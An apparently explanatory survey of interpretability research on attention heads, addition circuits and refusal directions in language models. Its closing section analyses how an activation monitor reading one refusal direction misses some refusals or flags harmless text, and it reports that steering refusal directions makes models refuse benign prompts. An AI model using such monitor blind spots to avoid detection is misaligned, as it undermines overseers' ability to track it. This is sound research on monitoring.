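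These tests are strong evidence that the heads specialize in different lengths of match, which refines the label "induction head". This difference is also consistent with the Mary and John circuit. The induction heads that Makelov and colleagues discuss there are 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9, and do not include 5.1. Only one token, "John", matches in the example sentence, so a head that needs two matching tokens should contribute little. Heads in other models may specialize differently. Kissane and colleagues cite a study of a two-layer model in which both induction heads examined used longer matches.

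Features can be a good source of hypotheses about heads, but it can still be hard to tell which head produces a given feature. In a small spare-time experiment, one person trained a TopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and found a feature that responds to the second occurrence of a recent word. Setting the output of head 3 in that layer to zero reduced the feature's activation by 57 percent, which suggested that the head produces the feature, but replacing the output with its average raised the activation by 7 percent.

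The two experiments lead to opposite conclusions about whether head 3 drives this feature, although they use the same unit and differ only in the intervention. Zero ablation may have removed a constant offset, while mean ablation may have preserved some of the signal because the average came from prompts that all contained a repeated token. The two methods don't always give different results, since ablating head 6 with either one reduced a second feature by about 30 percent. The experiment covered one model and one layer, so it only suggests that a link from a head to a feature may depend on how one ablates the head.

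### Why a head attended where it did

In the cases so far, features mostly added detail to an account based on heads. Anthropic's attribution graphs were based on features and lacked detail about attention. They held the attention weights fixed, so they could show that information had moved from one token to another but not why. For a prompt that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later ends in "Aunt", the graph correctly had a strong edge from the token "Sally" to the answer "Sally", but it didn't show the induction behind that edge.

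Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap by splitting up the attention scores as well. Before the softmax, a head's score for a pair of tokens is a product of the two residual-stream vectors with a matrix between them. If SAE features describe both vectors, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \left(d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j\right)$$

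A head's attention score can be approximated by a sum over pairs of features, where each pair contributes $a_i b_j \, d_i^\top W_{QK} d_j$. Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the token that attends, $b_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ at the token that receives attention, $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the features' directions, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The approximation leaves out terms from biases and reconstruction errors. With invented numbers, activations of 2 and 1.5 and a weight $d_i^\top W_{QK} d_j$ of 0.4 would contribute 1.2 to the score. Kissane and colleagues had used the same expansion for the route through head 8.6.

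The researchers also needed to know which head carried each edge. Between transcoder features that are many layers apart, the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially. They therefore trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer, and calculated each head's share of it:

$$L_h = a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\right) A^h$$

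Here $s$ and $t$ are the source and target features, with directions $v_s$ and $v_t$, and $A^h$ is the attention weight of head $h$ between the two tokens. The drawback is that effects through MLP blocks are no longer linear, as they were with transcoders, and may hold only for the given prompt.

In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that carried "Sally" forward matched both names in general and the names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from what these heads could match at "Sally", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with generic names for aunts. To get this effect, they had to intervene on 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads. They needed less than half as many when they froze the attention of all the other heads, which suggests that other heads had been compensating.

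The method also explained how the model answered the question about the end of the Second World War, where the original graph had shown only that the answer came from option B. Some heads attend to tokens with active "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Moving those features from option B to another option changed the model's answer. The graph still doesn't show in detail how the model identifies 1945 as correct, because error nodes hide the inputs from earlier tokens.

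A yes-or-no question about bananas gave a clearer reason to include heads in the analysis. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether bananas are yellow and "No" when asked whether they are red. In both graphs, features at "banana" feed into features for a plausible or an implausible statement. The features at "banana" differed slightly between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the opposite answers. The answers differed because different heads carried the edge between these features. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour matches, and another group attends to it when the colour doesn't match. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

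A graph that adds up the contributions of all the heads would merge these two routes, so it can contain the correct features and still omit the step that decides the answer. Identifying the heads and the feature pairs behind their attention supplies that step. However, tokens compete for attention through the softmax, and researchers still have to search by hand for the features that kept a head from attending elsewhere.

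### Heads on ordinary text

An explanation that fits an attention head on one kind of prompt may not explain much of what the head does in general. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for checking this. The tool shows a head's attention over a broad sample of text, groups similar uses, and splits individual attention scores into contributions from pairs of features.

Their first example extends induction. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended from "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. The features showed that it had matched the vowel sound at the end of a line. The copying step was the same as in ordinary induction. Similar heads match words across languages or match "aunt" with "uncle". The usual induction score underestimates such heads because it counts only repeated tokens, while features also reveal these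 other matches.

In another case, the attended token was misleading, but the features at that token explained the attention. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written Zambia-related features to that "a", and the attending head responds when a place doesn't belong with the others. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

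Looking at more text can also show that a head has several roles instead of one. Luger and colleagues examined a head known for measuring the length of a line, and found that it also links the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776" in 1776, and joins the pieces of long words. Principal components of its queries, keys and outputs separated these uses into clusters. Like head 10.2 in GPT-2 small, it seems to have unrelated functions.

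The head that selects multiple-choice answers showed the opposite pattern. None of its strongest examples in ordinary text was a multiple-choice question. It also helped the model classify sentiment and follow a dialogue, with different features active each time. Judged by its features, the head has several roles. But its key matrix maps features that are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream to similar directions, as if they all meant "this is the relevant content". Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one general role, but they checked only a few examples and aren't fully convinced.

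All ten of the features that Kissane and colleagues inspected for head 5.10 in GPT-2 small tracked the subject matter of the text. They counted the head as polysemantic, meaning that it has several roles, because some of the subjects were unrelated, but they noted that one could call it a general context head. This ambiguity weakens the estimate that 90 percent of the model's heads are polysemantic.

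Induction raises the same difficulty. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features that each predict one token by induction, such as "board" after an earlier "blackboard". Luger and colleagues point out that current sparse methods give each feature a single output direction. A head that can copy any token must therefore split into many features, even if one mechanism does all the copying. They would prefer units that resemble attention heads, with several output dimensions but only one role each. They suspect some of these units are spread over several heads, but they know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

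## Addition and refusal: neurons, directions and features compared

Different units of analysis gave mostly compatible accounts of indirect object identification and induction, but the published accounts of addition appear to conflict. Researchers who analysed neurons concluded that language models add by combining many rules of thumb, while researchers who analysed directions concluded that the models use a trigonometric algorithm. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), which follows addition through the layers of Llama 3 8B, presents these as opposing views. In a third account, based on transcoder features, the model computes the rough size of a sum and its last digit along separate paths. Working through 36 + 59 under each account shows how much they actually disagree.

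### Rules of thumb in single neurons

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied Llama 3 8B in most detail and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J (6B). Their prompts combined two numbers from 0 to 300, as in "226-68=". They first analyzed whole components, using activation patching to find an addition circuit of six attention heads and the MLP blocks, with a faithfulness of 0.97. Three of the heads help with all four arithmetic operations, each copying a different part of the prompt (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the last token, "=". A linear classifier could read the answer at "=" only from layer 16 onward, so the later MLP blocks seemed to produce it.

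This shows where the answer appears but not how the model computes it, so the researchers divided the blocks into neurons. They kept the 200 most important neurons in each later layer, about 1.4 percent, and set the rest to their average activations, and the circuit remained highly faithful. They then plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers and found that many neurons follow a simple rule. Some respond when a number or the result lies in a certain range, some when it leaves a certain remainder or contains certain digits, and some when the two numbers are equal.

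No single rule gives the answer to 36 + 59, but a few together can. Suppose that one neuron fires when the result is between 90 and 100, another when it is a multiple of 5, and another when it is odd. If each adds 1 to the logit of every answer that fits its rule, 95 wins:

| Answer | Between 90 and 100 | Multiple of 5 | Odd | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 93 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
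| 90 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 85 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 94 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They compared the prompts on which each neuron contributed most with the prompts that fit a rule, and assigned the neuron to that rule if more than 60 percent overlapped. By this standard, 91 percent of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation followed at least one rule. The figure depends partly on the method, because the researchers drew up the rules after looking at the neurons and allowed many different ranges and remainders. They acknowledge that others might have chosen different categories.

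Ablation gives better evidence. Ablating all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on prompts that fit the rule by 29 points on average, from 95 percent, and lowered it less on other prompts. Ablating neurons chosen separately for each prompt, using only the rules that the prompt satisfied, reduced accuracy far more than ablating the same number of other heuristic neurons. In Pythia 6.9B, ablating 25 of these chosen neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training tested.

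The account explains the model's mistakes less well. If the model failed because it had too few rules for some sums, the sums it got wrong should have had fewer matching neurons, but on average they had more. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer was only slightly lower for these sums.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked first at how models represent numbers. They worked mainly on GPT-J, with additional experiments on Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and used numbers from 0 to 99. After GPT-J's first layer, the residual stream at a number's token varies periodically as the number increases, with strong periods of 2, 5 and 10. It also contains a direction along which the numbers lie roughly in a straight line. They therefore modelled the vector for a number $a$ as

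$$h_a = C\,\Big(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\Big)^{\!\top}, \qquad T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

where $C$ is a matrix fitted to the activations. Each period works like a clock dial, and the linear term stretches the circles into a helix. To add two numbers, one adds their angles on every dial:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, less full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
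| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 |

The dial with period 100 would be enough if the model could read it exactly, but neighbouring sums are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. The dials with shorter periods separate them more clearly. The scheme has no equivalent of a carried digit, which may help explain why researchers couldn't isolate a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B.

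To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum, replaced the vector at the first number with a vector for a different number, and measured how much the logit of the new correct answer rose. The table gives the largest rise at any layer.

| Vector inserted | Rise in logit |
|---|---|
| The model's real vector | 8.34 |
| Helix, nine terms | 7.21 |
| Circles without the linear term | 6.83 |
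| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial, nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix kept 86 percent of the effect. A helix fitted to the same numbers in a scrambled order had no causal effect, so the formula wouldn't fit just anything.

The researchers found that, at the "=" token, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring in the helices for the two numbers. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. When the researchers kept one percent of the neurons and set the rest to their average values, the model could still complete 80 percent of the prompts. They described the input to each of the kept neurons as a sum of linear and cosine terms in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. Replacing the real inputs with these formulas preserved about 75 percent of the model's performance.

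They call the algorithm the "Clock", a name from earlier work on small transformers trained to add with remainders. But they could not find the step that combines the two helices. Rotating one angle by another requires multiplication, as in

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

and they could not isolate such a product in GPT-J. The earlier work also turned up a rival algorithm, called "Pizza", that some small transformers use to add with remainders. A helix before the MLP blocks and another one after them are therefore good evidence about the representation but weaker evidence about the algorithm. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B, which Kantamneni and Tegmark think probably uses a modified method.

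### Parallel paths in features

Ameisen and colleagues used a transcoder graph to analyse the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To label each feature, they plotted its activation at "=" for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

One path through the graph estimates the rough size of the sum. Features for adding something near 57 activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates one for "the sum is near 92". Another path computes the last digit, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activating one for "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two results favour 95. The researchers call the features in the middle of each path lookup-table features because they link a pair of inputs to a result, like an entry in a memorized addition table.

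The researchers then set groups of features to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as it would if it kept the tens digit and added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for separate size and last-digit paths than for the exact contents of the lookup table.

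Lindsey and colleagues found a more precise test outside arithmetic. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the publication year. The volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's first volume, 1959, ends in 9, so the publication year ends in 5. When they replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. An explanation that covers both a bare sum and a citation is much less likely to be a coincidence. This explanation also differs from the model's own account of how it added 36 and 59, which was that it had carried the 1.

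Ameisen and colleagues explain why a lookup step is necessary. Before its activation function, a transcoder feature that reads the two numbers receives one contribution from each, so its input $f$ satisfies

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

A transcoder feature's input is the sum of a separate contribution from each addend, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which means no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step. This constraint doesn't apply to a gated MLP neuron, which multiplies two such inputs. Transcoder features have no gate, so a transcoder would need lookup features even if the neurons it approximates did not.

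Like other transcoder graphs, this one doesn't explain attention, and some of its periodic-looking features are hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues suggest these features could be artefacts of an underlying periodic representation.

### Heuristic or part of a clock?

A neuron that fires for sums ending in 5 fits both the neuron account and the helix account. Suppose its input is $\cos(2\pi(n-5)/10)$, where $n$ is the sum, and it activates only when the input exceeds 0.9. For 95 the input is 1, and for 94 or 96 it is 0.81. Nikankin and colleagues measured neurons after the nonlinearity, where this one follows a rule about the last digit, while Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their formulas before the nonlinearity, where it is a cosine with a period of 10.

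*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that such neurons could also be parts of circuits that each handle one decimal digit. A neuron for a remainder of 4 after division by 5 might belong to the circuit for the units digit, and one for results from 200 to 290 to a circuit for a higher digit. A small exploratory look at neurons in Llama 3 8B was consistent with this, but the paper calls the result preliminary.

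GPT-J's mistakes can't distinguish between the accounts, because both predict errors of 10. On the dials with periods 2, 5 and 10, the numbers 85, 95 and 105 have identical angles, so a model that reads its clock imprecisely should make such errors. A model with accurate rules for the last digit and rough rules for size would make them too. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7 percent of cases and 10 too high in 27.9 percent. Failed carrying doesn't explain this, because the last digits were no more likely to add up to more than 10 when the answer was 10 too low.

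Groups of neurons give a better test than single neurons. If the rules are unrelated, there is no reason to expect neurons with the same period to have coordinated outputs. In a periodic code, they should write to the same plane, and their outputs should add up to a vector at the correct angle. Rotating that vector should also change the answer predictably, even on tasks the researchers didn't use to find it.

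Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, came closest to running this test, using Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model plain sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What month is six months after August?" They used DAS to find a subspace for the answer that appears after the MLP block in layer 18. They then selected the 28 neurons in that block, about 0.2 percent of the total, whose output vectors overlapped most with the subspace. Ablating these neurons reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 percent, while ablating all the other neurons in the block reduced it only to 86 percent.

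The 28 neurons fell into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group wrote to the plane for its own period. On "four hours after 18:00", the outputs within a group added up to a vector pointing towards 22. Feucht and colleagues also trained linear probes on plain sums alone to find these planes, then used the planes to steer the answers about months, weekdays and hours. We would expect this if the tasks shared a periodic code, but would have no reason to expect it if the model used unrelated rules.

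To find the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and only later converts 14 to February. When the researchers moved the result from questions about months into plain sums, the model gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60 percent of cases, and it never named a month. The extra 100 fits a periodic code because all the periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 fall at the same point in every cycle.

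These results still call for caution, because the steering needed ten times the normal strength and a search limited to one subspace could miss neurons that follow other rules. The researchers think they missed some neurons with long periods, since most of the remaining errors came from sums of two large numbers. They also studied one layer, while Nikankin and colleagues studied all the layers from 16 onward. Many neurons in those later layers may convert a finished sum into an answer rather than compute the sum.

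The study also suggests how the missing multiplication might be done. On the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one quantity through the gate and the other through the "up" input, then multiplied them. On plain sums, however, all 28 neurons read both numbers through both inputs. GPT-J's neurons have no gate, so the model must combine the numbers in some other way.

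The shape of a representation does not always show how a model computes, as addition with months illustrates. Llama 3.1 8B arranges the months in a circle at the token that names the month, but it does not use this circle to add. It adds in base ten, and the circle could not be reliably found at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had computed the sum.

### Separating the unit from the model

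Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the models and prompts. Both earlier studies included GPT-J, but its accuracy on addition was 23 percent in one and 80.5 percent in the other. Nikankin and colleagues used bare sums with numbers up to 300, while Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers up to 99 and added the instruction "Output ONLY a number." Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that GPT-J represents numbers from 100 upward in a different part of the space, so a helix fitted to numbers up to 99 may not describe most of the numbers in the neuron study.

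Kantamneni and Tegmark found their weakest evidence for the Clock in Llama 3.1 8B, but Feucht and colleagues found neurons with clear periods in the same model. The weak result therefore doesn't mean that the model lacks a periodic code. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix included only four periods, and leaving out 20 and 50 may have made the fit worse.

Training and tokenization can change how a model adds. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained on addition from scratch, the tokenizer determines whether periodic structure emerges. When each number is a single token, several strategies work, and the optimizer affects which representations the model learns. Long sums also produce different mistakes. According to research reviewed in *Close enough?* (2026), errors in ten-digit addition tend to be off by one, because noise pushes a carry signal across the boundary between two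 digits. A model may need a carry to add long numbers digit by digit, even if adding two-digit numbers in one step doesn't require one.

Apart from these differences, the accounts overlap a good deal. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the last-digit path has the same function as the dials with short periods, and the size path has the same function as the dial with period 100 and the linear term. Ameisen and colleagues describe their features as high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method. The best-supported reading is that many of the "heuristics" are parts of a coordinated periodic code, at least where Llama 3.1 8B computes the sum.

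Addition probably relies on more than the periodic code. Some important features in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to numbers that start with 9 or 95, a pattern that is hard to describe with cosines. Neurons that fire when the two numbers are equal depend on $a-b$, a term missing from the formula for GPT-J's neurons. In a model whose periodic neurons are already known, ablating only these other units would show how much they contribute.

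### One refusal direction or several

There is a similar dispute about refusal, but both accounts use directions. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that governs whether chat models refuse harmful requests. Strengthening it could make them refuse harmless ones too. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same direction serves every kind of refusal. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B on 11 sets of prompts. Some prompts were harmful, some lacked necessary information, and others asked for things a language model can't do or treated it as a person.

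The refusal direction for each set was the average activation on prompts that called for refusal minus the average on benign prompts. In Gemma, pairs of these directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, though a few pairs were almost perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled directions for refusals due to missing information or missing abilities.

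Yet strengthening almost any of these directions made the models refuse more prompts, both harmful and benign. On a balanced test set, Gemma normally refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the benign ones. When any one of the 11 directions was strengthened, it refused at least 92 percent of both. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. One made the model stress that it wasn't human, another made it say briefly that it didn't understand, and others made it mention harm or the law. In Qwen, however, the direction for incomplete requests left both refusal rates near 50 percent.

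SAE features help explain how different directions can have the same effect. Joad and colleagues found a small core of features that all kinds of refusal share, and a longer list that appears in only one or a few kinds. In a simplified example, a safety refusal might combine a shared feature with a safety feature, while a refusal from ignorance combines the same shared feature with one for uncertainty. If all the features are perpendicular and equally strong, the two directions are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.5. Strengthening either direction also strengthens the shared feature. Whether refusal has one direction or several therefore depends on whether one counts the shared feature or the combinations that include it. The feature labels are less certain, because an automated labelling system linked several shared features to harm on one dataset and to missing abilities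 on another.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared only two kinds of refusal but controlled the prompts more carefully. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, each set sharing a topic and format. Each set had one prompt the model should refuse because it couldn't know the answer, one it should refuse because the request was unsafe, and an answerable version of each. Across six models, the two refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. This is higher than most of the Gemma figures, perhaps because the prompts matched in topic or because the researchers chose the best layer. Differences between the two kinds of refusal emerged mainly in later layers.

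Different methods can find different directions even for one kind of refusal. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) looked for the direction that separates refusals from confident wrong answers in Qwen3 1.7B. A linear classifier, an SAE feature and direct optimization gave three directions that were 50 to 81 degrees apart. Strengthening any of them made the model begin a refusal in most cases where it would otherwise have answered wrongly. But only about a third of these openings led to a real refusal, the same share as when Kazei forced the opening words without changing any activations. The directions seem to control how the answer begins more than whether the model detects that it lacks the answer.

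### What a monitor on one direction would miss

A monitor could project each activation onto one refusal direction and raise an alarm when the value is high. The steering results might suggest that any refusal direction would do, but reading a direction is a different task from pushing along it. A strong push can trigger refusal through the shared feature alone, whereas a monitor has to distinguish small differences between ordinary activations. In the simplified example, a monitor that uses the safety direction, scaled to unit length, would read:

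| Text | Shared feature | Safety feature | Uncertainty feature | Monitor's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety refusal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Refusal from ignorance | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Harmless text about a dangerous subject | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |

With a threshold of 1, the monitor misses the refusal from ignorance. With a threshold of 0.7, it catches that refusal but also flags the harmless text. No threshold separates the last two rows, because the direction mixes the shared feature with the safety feature. A monitor that read only the shared feature would separate them, but it wouldn't show why the model was refusing.

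In real models, transfer between kinds of refusal can be asymmetrical. Son and colleagues trained classifiers on one kind of refusal and tested them on another. Those trained on safety refusals recognised refusals from ignorance with 80 to 86 percent accuracy. Those trained on refusals from ignorance were about 95 percent accurate on their own kind but only 58 to 63 percent accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50 percent. A developer who tested such a classifier only on refusals from ignorance would greatly overestimate its reliability on safety refusals.

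A low reading on the refusal direction also doesn't show that the model represents a request as harmless. Joad and colleagues cite 2026 work by Zhang and Sun that separates a direction for detecting harm from one for carrying out a refusal. A model could therefore represent a request as harmful while its activations move little along the refusal direction. A monitor meant to show whether the model has detected harm should measure that property directly, and one meant to catch every kind of refusal should be tested on each kind, at the layer where it will run.
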